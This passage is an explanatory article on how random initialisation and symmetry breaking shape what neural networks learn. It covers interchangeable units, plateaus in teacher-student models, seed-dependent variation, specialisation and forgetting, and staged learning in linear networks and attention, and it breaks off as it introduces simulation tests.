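# How initialisation and symmetry breaking in training shape what neural networks learn

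## Weights, symmetries and starting points

Initialisation is the choice of the numbers a neural network starts training with. Symmetry breaking is the process by which parts of the network that start out equal, or nearly equal, become different during training. Many settings of the network's numbers fit the same training data, but networks with different settings can give different outputs on other kinds of input. The starting numbers, and the order in which interchangeable parts become different, help determine which setting a training run reaches.

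A neural network is a function with adjustable constants called weights. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training data, and the gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is the step size. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) used this kind of repeated adjustment in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* to train networks with "hidden" units, which are part of neither the input nor the output.

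Practitioners usually compute each gradient on a small random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. This is called stochastic gradient descent. Theorists often let the step size shrink towards zero, so that the weights follow a smooth path called gradient flow, with dw/dt = −∂L/∂w. They can then solve a differential equation instead of tracking individual steps.

A layer of a network consists of many units with the same design but different weights. The simplest unit is a hidden neuron. It multiplies each input by an incoming weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the output on through outgoing weights. The most common nonlinear function is the ReLU, relu(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero. In image networks, the unit is often a convolutional kernel, a small grid of weights applied at every position of the image.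 In transformers, the networks behind current language models, the unit can be an attention head. For each position in a text, an attention head scores the other positions, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and uses these shares to compute a weighted average of the information at those positions.

A neural network's first weights almost always come from a random number generator. The seed is the number that fixes the generator's output, and so fixes the starting weights. It usually also fixes the order in which training goes through the data, so "the effect of the seed" can mean the effect of the starting weights, the data order or both.

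The initialisation scale is the typical size of a network's random starting weights. The textbook reason to control it is numerical stability. Dive into Deep Learning's *Numerical Stability and Initialization* multiplies a hundred random four-by-four matrices together, as a deep network in effect does, and gets entries of around 10^24. The standard remedy, Xavier initialisation, draws a layer's weights with mean zero and variance 2/(n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out are the layer's numbers of inputs and outputs, to keep signals and gradients from exploding or vanishing. Since 2018, researchers have found that the scale also affects what kind of solution the network learns. Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so the weights move towards zero unless fitting the data keeps them larger.

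### Interchangeable units

Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's list of weights but not the function it computes, because the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. This is called permutation symmetry, and a layer of H units has H! (H factorial) such orderings.

The number of equivalent weight settings grows quickly with the size of a layer. In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) counted them for neurons that use tanh, an S-shaped function. With tanh, one can not only reorder the neurons but also flip the sign of all the weights into and out of a neuron without changing the network's output. A layer of H neurons therefore has 2^H·H! equivalent settings, or 3.7 billion for ten neurons. Except in degenerate cases, any best setting of the weights has a vast number of equally good copies.

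In the strictest sense, a parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same on every possible input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys parameter symmetries. Attention heads have a permutation symmetry, because reordering them along with the corresponding blocks of the output matrix doesn't change what the transformer computes.

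ReLU neurons also have a rescaling symmetry. For any positive number α, relu(αz) = α·relu(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias (the constant that many neurons add to the sum) by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, an incoming weight of 0.5 with an outgoing weight of 0.5 has the same effect as 1 with 0.25. Reordering neurons creates separate copies of a solution in the space of weights, and rescaling extends each copy into a continuous surface along which the loss does not change.

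Zhao and colleagues report that, under known conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same weights up to reordering and sign flips. But two ReLU networks can compute the same function even when no reordering or rescaling turns one's weights into the other's. For example, a single neuron relu(ax + b) outputs zero everywhere if a and b are both zero, and also if a = 0 and b = −1. Comparing two trained networks weight by weight is therefore a poor way to find out whether they learned the same thing.

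### Two identical units

Interchangeable units are harmless as long as they differ. The trouble comes if they start out equal.

The smallest case has two ReLU neurons, one input x and the output v1·relu(u1·x) + v2·relu(u2·x). All four weights start at 0.5. The only training example is x = 1 with target 1. The loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1.

Each neuron outputs 0.5 and contributes 0.25, so the network outputs 0.5 and the error (output minus target) is −0.5. The derivative of the loss with respect to v1 is the error times the neuron's output, −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. The derivative with respect to u1 is the error times v1 times x, which is also −0.25. The second neuron has the same weights and input, so its derivatives are the same. Every weight increases by 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, to 0.525.

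The neurons are equal again after this step, so the next step changes them equally, and so does every later step. The weights rise together towards 0.707, where the output is 1 and the loss is zero. Throughout training, the network acts as if it had only one neuron.

On this data that does no harm, since one neuron is enough to fit one point. But if we add a second example, x = −1 with target 1, both neurons output zero there, so the gradient from that example is zero and its error never changes. If u2 had started at −0.5, the second neuron would have been active exactly where the first is not, and training would have fitted both points. Dive into Deep Learning makes the general argument that a hidden layer whose weights all start at the same constant behaves as if it had a single unit, however wide it is. Gradient descent alone never breaks this symmetry, but dropout, which switches off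 random units during training, would.

A small difference between the units is enough for training to start separating them. If u2 in the single example starts at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the outgoing weights, which began equal, are 0.5225 and 0.527 after one step, and the gap between the two neurons' contributions has grown from 0.05 to about 0.055. The difference in the incoming weights has made the outgoing weights differ too, and each difference now increases the other. In real networks, almost any difference is enough. Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2019), in *Is Feature Diversity Necessary in Neural Network Initialization?*, found that starting with identical features harms training, but that a little added noise counteracts the harm, and that even the tiny irregularities of ordinary GPU arithmetic provide enough noise. They also built a deep convolutional network with identical features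 and almost all weights initially at zero, and trained it to the same accuracy as its conventionally initialised counterpart.

Exactly equal units are therefore mainly of theoretical interest. In practice, the questions are how long nearly equal units take to separate, which researchers studied in 1995, and in which directions they move.

A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some direction. The same small network has one where all four weights are zero. Every derivative there is zero because each contains a factor that is zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged, but raising u1 and v1 together lowers the loss. Training also starts slowly near a saddle point. With all four weights starting at 0.01, the loss falls only from 0.500 to 0.491 over the first twenty steps, then drops to about 0.03 by the fiftieth. The flat stretch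 is called a plateau, and someone who stopped the run at step twenty would conclude that the network was not learning.

Permutation symmetry creates its own saddle points. In *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019) constructed smooth paths from one best setting of the weights to a reordered copy of it. Along each path, the weight vectors of two neurons must meet and change places, and the gradient is zero where they meet. The gradient vanishes there because no small change to the merged pair, acting as one neuron, would lower the loss. Equality alone is not enough, since the neurons in the example above coincide at 0.5 but the gradient is nonzero. If separating the two neurons would lower the loss, the network is at a saddle.

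"Symmetry breaking" is a slightly misleading name for leaving a state in which neurons have the same weights, because only the equality of the neurons in a particular run is lost. Suppose training ends with one neuron's weights at 0.9 and the other's at 0.4. The neurons have specialised and the state of the weights is no longer symmetric, but swapping them still leaves the output unchanged. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe specialisation as reminiscent of symmetry breaking in physics, while the network's permutation invariance stays exact throughout. Over many random starts, each neuron can be equally likely to end up in either role.

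### Same weights, same function?

Whether the starting point of training affects the result depends on how one defines the result, and people often confuse the answer for one definition with the answer for another.

The final weights of a neural network depend on its starting weights. Suppose a network is trained from random weights, then trained again from the same weights with two neurons in the same hidden layer swapped, using the same data in the same order. Every step of the second run is the swapped version of the first, so the second run ends at the swapped weights. This sort of dependence is uninteresting because both trained networks compute the same function.

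Rescaling does not cancel out so neatly. Take the two-neuron example and start both neurons at u = 1 and v = 0.25, which gives the same function as before. After one step the output is 0.6075, where the original start gave 0.551. Two starting points that compute the same thing can train differently, because the gradient depends on the weights themselves and not only on the function. (Weight decay also tells them apart, since the squares of the weights add up to more in the lopsided version.)

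*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) gives the clearest evidence on whether the final function depends on the starting point, at least for ordinary test data, meaning new inputs of the same kind as the training data. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and changed only the randomness between runs. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. He then split the test images into two halves and found that runs that did well on one half were barely better than average on the other. The top quarter of runs on one half beat the average on the other by 0.02 points. Jordan estimates that true accuracy, on the whole population from which the test images came, has a standard deviation of about 0.03 points between runs.

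The networks make about the same number of mistakes, but not the same mistakes. On one test image, 36.2% of them gave the right label and the rest gave a wrong one. Stable accuracy therefore supports "the seed doesn't matter" as a claim about how well the networks perform, but not as a claim about what they compute.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much language models trained with different seeds differed in their predicted probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). During training, the predictions first converged sharply, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. The smaller models never reached this last phase. The seed's effect on the learned function can therefore depend on the model's size and the stage of training.

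An effect of the seed need not be an effect of the starting weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varies the starting weights and the data order separately for a language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. Each figure comes from five runs, so the small differences between them mean little, but two independent sources of variation of that size should have combined to about 0.0105. This suggests that training amplifies any disturbance to roughly the same level. Jordan's replication of earlier work supports this reading, finding that a change to a single bit of the starting weights can produce the full amount of disagreement between runs, although this depended on how long training lasted. If this reading is right,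 much of the variation on ordinary test data comes from training's general sensitivity to disturbances, and the starting weights carry no special information about where training will end.

Accuracy varies more between runs out of distribution, on kinds of input that the training data did not contain. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Their accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.257 points, more than seven times as much, on a test set of sketches of the same sorts of object. He doesn't explain the difference. One explanation that fits the argument so far, though his experiment does not test it, is that the training data constrain what a network does with photographs but put little constraint on what it does with drawings, so runs can differ more on drawings.

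Differences between training runs can be much larger than a quarter of a point. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers that differed only in starting weights and data order. The training text gave geometric relations, such as distances, between 5,175 cities, but not their coordinates. All the runs finished with losses within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then trained each model further on a new task about angles, using only sets of cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested it on sets that mixed the two. Accuracy on the mixed sets ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. On new unmixed sets, the median model scored 0.89, and models that failed the mixed test did as well as those that passed.

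The range makes the typical run look better than it was, since 216 of the 278 models did no better than the band the researchers treat as failure, and only three reached 0.40. The results also come from a toy world, which the researchers chose because they could know its true geometry. Still, the loss was close to useless for identifying the best runs, since only two of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 best.

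Yang and Park recombined the initialisations and data orders from ten runs. A run's original score did not predict how its initialisation would do with other data orders, or how its data order would do with other initialisations. In this setup, starting weights were good only in combination with a particular data order.

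## From 1995: how identical hidden units come to differ

As the two-neuron example showed, a small difference between two units can grow during training. In 1995, researchers used methods from statistical physics to show how fast it grows and what the network computes in the meantime. Michael Biehl and Holm Schwarze introduced the approach, and Saad and Solla's *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* extended it to any number of hidden units.

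### A student and a teacher

The teacher-student model lets researchers measure specialisation, which is difficult with ordinary data because nobody knows in advance which unit should learn what. A fixed network, the teacher, labels random inputs with its own outputs, and another network, the student, trains on the labelled examples. If both have the same number of hidden units, the student can reach zero error by matching each of its units to a different teacher unit.

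In Saad and Solla's setup, the student has K hidden units, the teacher has M, and both take N inputs. Every hidden unit applies an S-shaped function to the weighted sum of its inputs, and every outgoing weight stays at 1, so training changes only the incoming weights. The inputs are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. Each training step uses a fresh example, so the student cannot memorise its data.

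Let J_i be the list of incoming weights of student unit i, and B_n that of teacher unit n. An overlap is the dot product of two such lists:

- R_in = J_i·B_n measures how closely student unit i resembles teacher unit n.
- Q_ik = J_i·J_k measures how closely two student units resemble each other. Q_ii is the squared length of J_i.
- T_nm = B_n·B_m does the same for the teacher and never changes.

These overlaps are enough to describe learning. A weighted sum of many independent inputs is close to a Gaussian random variable, and the variances and correlations of a set of Gaussian variables determine everything about them. Here these are the overlaps, so the overlaps alone determine the student's average error on new inputs and the average effect of a training step. If t is the number of examples divided by N, the overlaps follow a set of differential equations in t. Saad and Solla, in *On-Line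 Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, write out the equations in full and note that they become exact as N grows. For three student units and three teacher units, the equations use fifteen changing numbers (nine values of R and six of Q) in place of all the student's weights.

### The plateau

In Saad and Solla's main example, the student and teacher each have three hidden units, the step size is 0.1, and the teacher vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. The student's overlaps start between 0 and 10^-12.

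The error falls quickly at first. A student that always outputs zero would have an average error of 0.5 on this task, and the theoretical plateau for small steps is 0.0203. About 96% of that error is therefore gone before any student unit resembles one teacher unit more than another. On the plateau, every R is about 0.26 and every Q is close to 0.2, so all three student units point in the same direction, along the sum of the three teacher vectors.

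The error then stays almost flat for a long time. Eventually each student unit's overlap with one teacher unit rises towards 1 while its other overlaps fall to zero, and the error decays exponentially to zero. The random start determines which student unit matches which teacher unit.

The student's weight vectors are not identical on the plateau. Unless the steps are very small, each also has a component at right angles to all the teacher vectors, and these components differ from unit to unit. They add a little error and do not help distinguish the teacher's units from one another. Someone who compared only the raw weights could mistake these differences for a sign that the student's units had begun to specialise in different teacher units.

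The loss curve is also a poor guide to when specialisation begins. Saad and Solla found that the disturbance that ends the plateau raises one of a unit's overlaps by a small amount r and lowers each of the others by r/(K − 1). To first order this leaves the error unchanged, so specialisation is under way well before the loss drops.

### How long the plateau lasts

Take two student units on the plateau and let Δ be the difference between them, for example in their overlap with one teacher unit. Swapping the units turns Δ into −Δ and leaves the function alone, so the rate of change of Δ must also flip sign. It can contain terms in Δ and Δ³, but no constant and no term in Δ². While Δ is tiny, only the first term matters:

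dΔ/dt = kΔ, and so Δ(t) = d·exp(kt).

Here d is the starting difference, and k is positive because the plateau is unstable. The plateau ends when Δ has grown to about the size of the overlaps themselves, which is roughly 1. Setting d·exp(kt) = 1 gives

t ≈ (1/k)·ln(1/d).

Making the starting difference ten times smaller adds ln(10)/k, or about 2.3/k, to the length of the plateau, however small the difference already was.

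Saad and Solla calculated that, for a small step size η, the difference grows at a rate k = η/τ, where τ = (π/2K)·(2K − 1)^(1/2)·(2K + 1)^(3/2). For three hidden units (K = 3), τ is about 21.7, so at a step size of 0.1 the difference grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 217 units of time. Growing from 10^-12 to 1 takes about 6,000 units of time, and starting from 10^-13 would take about 6,500.

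The plateau in this example is longer than it would be in most real networks. Random weight vectors with N entries have overlaps of order 1/√N, so overlaps of 10^-12 would require about 10^24 inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the starting difference is about 0.03, and the formula gives a plateau of about 750 units, an eighth as long as the one in the example.

Wider students take longer to specialise. For large K, τ is close to 2πK, so the plateau lengthens in proportion to the number of units. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) reports that when the student has more units than the teacher, the plateau's length still grows in proportion to K, while its height stays the same. The length also depends on the logarithm of the variance of the starting overlaps, as expected from the argument above.

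Blumenfeld and colleagues could rely on rounding errors to separate identical features, possibly because the time a difference takes to grow depends on the logarithm of its initial size. A difference of one part in ten million, about the precision of 32-bit arithmetic, takes only 2.3 times as long to reach full size as a difference of one part in a thousand.

### Two ReLU neurons

The 1995 equations describe the plateau well, but there was no rigorous account of how training reaches and leaves it, even for two ReLU neurons. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) provided much of that account in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*. Their teacher outputs relu(v1·x) + relu(v2·x), where v1 and v2 are unit vectors and the angle φ between them is at most 90 degrees. The student has the same form and starts with small weights. It follows gradient flow on the exact average loss over Gaussian inputs, as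 if it had unlimited data.

The bisector lies halfway between v1 and v2, and the splitting direction runs from one to the other. Moving an input along the bisector changes the teacher's output linearly, to a first approximation. Moving it either way along the splitting direction has the same effect, because reversing the move only swaps the roles of v1 and v2. The data therefore contain only a weaker, quadratic signal about the splitting direction.

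While the student's weights are tiny, its two neurons barely affect each other's gradients. Both turn quickly towards the bisector and then grow until the gradient vanishes at the bisector saddle. This saddle is a two-neuron version of the plateau state, which Fukumizu and Amari had traced in 2000 to the smaller networks nested inside a larger one. The neurons then separate because of the term in the loss that couples them. Many theoretical papers drop this term for convenience, but Li and colleagues prove that without it the best direction for every student neuron is the bisector, so training would never separate them.

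Near the saddle, the split between the neurons grows at the rate

k = 2·sin(φ/2) / [(π − φ/2)·cos(φ/2) + sin(φ/2)].

This is about 0.60 when the teacher's neurons are at right angles and 0.17 when they are 30 degrees apart. The more alike the teacher's neurons are, the longer the student's take to separate. Splits in directions outside the plane of v1 and v2 also grow, but at half the rate.

For starting weights drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the time to escape is

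T ≈ (1/k − 1)·ln(1/σ) + ½·ln N,

up to a bounded error. The form is logarithmic again, but the −1 makes the wait shorter than the simple formula would. The gap between the two neurons along the splitting direction starts to grow before they reach the saddle, and it grows fastest while their weights are tiny. With teacher neurons at right angles, making the starting weights ten times smaller adds about 1.6 units of time. Multiplying the number of inputs by ten adds about 1.15, because the neurons' weight vectors are then longer at the start, which weakens this early growth.

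The theorem requires very small initial weights. It also requires both neurons to start with a positive component along the bisector and on opposite sides of it, which at most one random start in eight satisfies. The simulations used random starts at σ = 10^-4, with five seeds for each point. Li and colleagues plotted the escape time against ln N and report fitted slopes of 0.48 and 0.55, compared with 0.5 in the formula. The time from escape to the final solution hardly depended on N. The logarithmic law therefore seems to hold for more starting points than the proof covers, though five seeds is a modest test. There is not yet a proof that covers nearly all random starts.

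A separate result, which doesn't need these conditions, shows that every point where the gradient vanishes and both student neurons are nonzero is either a perfect solution or a saddle. From almost every start, the student ends up matching the teacher exactly. In this model, the starting weights therefore determine which student neuron matches which teacher neuron and how long that takes, but not the function the student finally computes.

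### When there are units to spare

That result depends on the student having exactly as many neurons as the teacher. If the teacher has one neuron and the student has two, with outgoing weights that are also trained, both student neurons can point in the teacher's direction and share the output in any proportion, or one can produce all of it while the other contributes nothing. All these arrangements have zero error, so the initial weights can have a lasting effect on which one the student learns.

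Goldt, Advani and colleagues linked specialisation to the type of unit in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019). In their experiments, students with S-shaped units specialised, while all the units in ReLU students kept some overlap with the teacher's units. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues argue in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) that the starting weights matter more. By choosing these weights carefully, they trained a ReLU student that specialised and a student with S-shaped units that did not.

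They then varied the start systematically for one teacher neuron and two student neurons. They set the student's starting outgoing weights, or readout weights, to r·cos θ and r·sin θ. At θ = 0 one of these weights is zero, and at θ = 45 degrees the two are equal. To measure specialisation, they computed each neuron's share p of the total activity after training, weighted by its readout, and took the entropy −Σ p·ln p. The entropy is zero if one neuron does everything and 0.69 if the two contribute equally. The angle θ had the strongest influence on the result, for both types of unit, and the overall sizes of the weights in the two layers mattered as well. Unequal readout weights led to specialised solutions and equal ones to shared solutions. (The paper's abstract attributes specialisation to "high weight entropy", but by its own definition and diagrams, unequal weights have low entropy.)

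Part of this is built in, since a neuron whose readout weight starts at zero begins at a disadvantage. To explain why the disadvantage can last, Jarvis and colleagues analysed a simpler network without nonlinear functions. Each hidden neuron forms a pathway with incoming weights w and readout weight h. Under gradient flow, h² and w·w change at the same rate, so their difference λ = h² − w·w keeps its starting value throughout training. With suitably normalised inputs, a pathway's learning speed depends on √(4s² + λ²), where s is the strength of the input-output relationship that remains to be learned. A pathway with a larger λ learns faster, which slows the other pathway by leaving it less to learn. If the faster pathway finishes before the slower one has properly started, the network has specialised.

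Rescaling a neuron changes λ, so two initialisations that compute the same function can lead to different solutions. The researchers assumed that each pathway lines up with the structure of the data early in training, and considered only cases where the readout weight is the larger.

#### Learning a second task

Specialised and shared solutions can have the same error on the task that produced them but behave differently when the student then learns another task. Jarvis and colleagues trained a student on one teacher and then on another, keeping its incoming weights but giving it new readout weights, and measured how much worse it became at the original task.

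A student that had not specialised forgot less the more similar the tasks were, while one that had specialised could forget most when the tasks were moderately similar. With very different tasks, the specialised student could use its idle neuron for the new task and leave the trained neuron mostly alone, but with moderately similar tasks it altered the trained neuron. Earlier research had reported this pattern under the name "Maslow's hammer". The pattern disappeared when the new readout weights began large and unequal, because even a specialised student then reused its trained neuron.

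This difference affects how well methods that protect old knowledge work. Elastic weight consolidation estimates each weight's importance to the old task, F_i, and adds the penalty (ξ/2)·Σ F_i·(W_i − W_i*)² to the new loss, where W_i* is the weight's old value and ξ sets the penalty's strength. In the specialised student, a ξ of 0.01 or 0.0001 kept the trained neuron in place and left the other free to change, and the student ended with low error on both tasks. In the shared student, both neurons were equally important to the old task. A strong penalty (ξ = 1) froze both and prevented new learning, while a weak one (ξ = 10^-6) let both change, and the student lost what it had learned on the old task.

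Tests on images gave some support. One network compressed pictures of simple 3D scenes into a few numbers and then reconstructed the pictures from them. Smaller starting weights in its early layers and larger ones in its readout layer made each number more likely to track a single property of the scene, with similar reconstruction error. In a two-task experiment on MNIST handwritten digits, the forgetting curves had the same shapes as those of the simple model. Jarvis and colleagues call the 3D-scene experiment, which used four seeds, preliminary and the digit comparison mainly qualitative.

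The two-neuron student is still a useful model for runs that look alike but behave differently. Yang and Park's transformers also had nearly equal losses and diverged only after further training on a new task. Uneven specialisation could produce such a spread in results, but nobody has shown that it caused theirs.

### What carries over to real networks

The logarithmic law requires little more than two interchangeable units and an unstable state in which they compute the same function. Convolutional kernels and attention heads are also interchangeable, so the argument applies to them wherever training with plain gradient descent brings them near such a state. The growth rate k depends on the task and the architecture, and there is no general formula for it.

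Plateaus of this kind also appear outside the original model. Freeman and Saad (1997), in *The Dynamics of On-line Learning in Radial Basis Function Networks*, found the same sequence of a symmetric phase, symmetry breaking and convergence in networks whose units respond to how close an input is to a stored centre. Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, observed plateaus even without an endless supply of fresh examples, in simulations that trained repeatedly on a fixed, limited set, when the learning rate was small enough.

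With limited data, though, longer training may not be enough for the hidden units to specialise. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* analyses which state a student network settles into for a given amount of training data. With too few examples, the student stays unspecialised. As the number of examples increases, specialisation sets in gradually for two hidden units and abruptly for three or more. A flat loss curve can therefore mean that the units need more time or more data.

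The greatest simplification is in the data. Independent Gaussian inputs have none of the structure of photographs or text, and a real task does not come with a teacher whose hidden units we can count. It is therefore hard to tell whether a practical network has more hidden units than it needs, and that determines whether its starting weights can affect more than the labelling of its units. Jarvis and colleagues name the artificial inputs as a limitation and propose tests with more structured data.

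The teachers in these examples were also unusual in having units of equal strength, so all the student's units specialised together. Saad and Solla found that when some teacher units are stronger than others, the student leaves the plateau in stages and matches the strongest units first.

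## From 2013: networks that learn one component at a time

Networks without nonlinear functions also learn the strongest parts of a task first. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived an exact formula for how these networks train from a special class of starting weights, and found that it also approximates training from small random weights.

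### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another. With one hidden layer, the output is W2·W1·x. The product of two matrices is a matrix, so the extra layer adds no new functions, but it changes training. The gradient for each matrix contains the other matrix, so each layer's learning speed depends on the other layer's weights.

Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance. One matrix, of the correlations between inputs and outputs, then contains all the information relevant to learning. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into components. Each component links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs, and its singular value s is the strength of the link. If the task were to list the properties of living things, a strong component might link the distinction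 between plants and animals to the many properties that differ between them, and a weaker one might do the same for birds and fish.

The special starting weights keep the components from overlapping in the hidden layer, so each component learns independently of the rest. Two numbers describe it: w1, its strength in the first layer, and w2, its strength in the second. Under gradient flow, with time in units of one over the learning rate,

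dw1/dt = w2(s − w1w2) and dw2/dt = w1(s − w1w2).

The difference w1² − w2² never changes, which is the same conservation law that Jarvis and colleagues used to explain why one pathway can outpace another. If w1 and w2 start equal, they stay equal, and their product a, the strength learned so far, follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Growth is slow while a is small, fastest at a = s/2, and slow again as a approaches s. From a starting value a0, the component reaches half its final strength at

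t = (1/2s)·ln(s/a0 − 1).

If two components have strengths 3 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the strong one is half learned at t = 1.33 and the weak one at t = 3.45. When the strong component is 90% learned, the weak one is only 3% learned, so the loss drops, stays nearly flat for a while and drops again. If both start at 0.1 instead, they are half learned at t = 0.56 and t = 1.10. The weak component is then already 42% learned when the strong one reaches 90%, so the two stages merge into one.

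Both starts eventually lead to the same function. The loss of a deep linear network has saddle points, but its only local minima are the best solutions. If the hidden layer has too few units for all the components, many selections of components give a zero gradient, but only the selection of the strongest ones is stable. Here the starting weights affect when the network learns each component, but not which ones it ends up learning.

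The timing still matters if training stops early. At t = 2.5 in the example, the run that started at 0.001 has learned 13% of the weak component and the run that started at 0.1 has learned 94%, so stopping both runs there would produce two different functions.

Saxe and colleagues checked the formula against simulations with 32 items, each with 1,000 features, generated from a branching tree. The formula matched the learning curves of linear networks that started from small random weights reasonably well, although learning was somewhat delayed because components competed for the same hidden units. It also came close for a network of tanh units trained on the same data. The researchers warned that the match for tanh units probably depends on the task, because tanh is nearly linear only while its input is small.

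Psychologists had long used nonlinear networks to model how infants learn concepts. According to the review chapter *Neural networks* (2023), later research showed that deep linear networks reproduce much of the same behaviour, including the gradual differentiation of categories. In a tree-structured dataset, the broad divisions are stronger components than the fine ones, so the network learns the broad divisions first.

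### Small networks inside large ones

The formula relies on linear algebra that doesn't carry over to nonlinear networks. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) explain staged learning more generally, covering hidden neurons, convolutional kernels and attention heads. They measure a solution's complexity by its effective width, the smallest number of units that could express it. A linear network's effective width is the number of components it has learned (the rank of its overall matrix). For a ReLU network, it corresponds to the number of kinks in the function.

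Their explanation starts from the fact that the solutions of narrow networks reappear inside wider ones. In the earlier example, the two training points are x = 1 and x = −1, both with target 1, and the ReLU neurons have no biases. A single neuron can fit one of the points but not both, so its lowest loss is 0.5, counting half the squared error at each point. If it fits x = 1, adding a second neuron with incoming and outgoing weights of zero leaves the function unchanged. The gradient also stays zero, because the first neuron was already at its best and every derivative for the second contains a factor of zero. But giving the second neuron a small negative incoming weight and a small positive outgoing weight would produce some output at x = −1 and lower the loss, so the best solution of the one-neuron network is a saddle point of the two-neuron network.

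In 2000, Fukumizu and Amari found two general ways to do this: add a unit with zero weights, as here, or duplicate a unit and split its outgoing weight v between the copies, as γv and (1 − γ)v. Zhang and colleagues add two more. With ReLU neurons, the copy's incoming weights can be any positive multiple of the original's, as long as the outgoing weights compensate. With linear units, the new unit can be any combination of the existing ones. In every case, the wide network's gradients are zero because they are equal or proportional to the narrow network's, which are zero. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the saddles that training visited came from adding a zero unit or from one of the two new constructions, not from plain duplicates.

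Repeating the construction gives a nested series in which the best one-unit solution is a stationary point of the two-unit network, the best two-unit solution is a stationary point of the three-unit network, and so on. The proof covers networks of any depth, as well as standard attention heads.

These points are not always saddles. If both neurons in the example respond only to x = 1, no small change to either one would lower the loss, so the network is at a local minimum and never gets beyond an effective width of one. Zhang and colleagues cite proofs that nested solutions are saddles in deep linear networks, and in other architectures under mild conditions.

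They next ask what keeps training simple between one saddle and the next. An invariant manifold is a set of weight settings that gradient flow cannot leave once it is inside. The settings in which two neurons have equal weights form one, since equal neurons stay equal. Zhang and colleagues list three others:

- A unit whose weights are all zero keeps them at zero, provided that it outputs zero for every input.
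- Two ReLU neurons with proportional weights stay proportional.
- Linear units whose weights are combinations of one another's remain so.

Each such constraint lowers the effective width by one, so a network with ten units and eight of these constraints acts like a two-unit network while they hold.

Training can move from one saddle to another along these manifolds, a process researchers call saddle-to-saddle dynamics. If the weights are at a saddle with effective width h and a small disturbance breaks exactly one constraint, they move onto a manifold with effective width h + 1. Gradient flow keeps them on that manifold until they reach a stationary point. If the full network could reach a lower loss, this point is typically another saddle, where the process can repeat. The loss is nearly flat around each saddle and falls steeply in between.

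A random start, however, breaks every constraint at once. Training can follow the route even approximately only if one departure from the constraints grows to full size while the others are still tiny.

### What separates the stages

In linear networks, this separation comes from the data. While the weights are small, each unit's weights along component k grow in proportion to exp(s_k·t), where s_k is the component's strength. If the weights start at size ε, those along the strongest component reach size 1 at time ln(1/ε)/s_1. By then, those along the second have reached only ε^(1 − s_2/s_1). With strengths of 3 and 1 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.01.

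This happens in all the units at once. Exponential growth preserves ratios, so if one unit starts at 0.010 along the strongest component and another at 0.009, the second is at 0.9 when the first reaches 1. The units all end up pointing in the same direction and share the first component among them. The weight matrix has low rank, but no single unit encodes what the network has learned.

Linear attention behaves differently. An attention head computes its scores by multiplying two sets of weights, called keys and queries, and linear attention leaves out the step that turns the scores into shares. A head's contribution therefore depends on a product of its key and query weights, and Zhang and colleagues call such units quadratic. The larger the unit's weights already are, the faster they grow in proportion to their size. The simplest equation with this property is

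dv/dt = v², with solution v(t) = 1/(1/v0 − t),

where v0 is the starting value. Starts of 0.010 and 0.009 become 1 and 0.083 at t = 99. A lead of 11% has become a twelvefold lead. If both starts are ten times smaller, the second unit is only at 0.009 when the first reaches 1.

One unit therefore becomes large while the rest stay close to zero. After it settles, the next-fastest unit grows large, and the process repeats. The network again learns in stages, but its weights are sparse because each stage adds only one large unit. Zhang and colleagues prove this separation for a simplified system that approximates training near zero, when the network has a single output and the relevant matrix of data correlations has both positive and negative eigenvalues. Their argument for the later stages is informal.

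In linear attention, the starting weights determine which head learns first, but the heads are interchangeable, like neurons in the same layer, so the network can learn the same function whichever head that is. The random start affects the function only if it changes more than the order of the heads, for example by leading the first head to a different solution or by delaying a stage of learning until after training has stopped.

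### Tests of the two mechanisms

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested in simulations.

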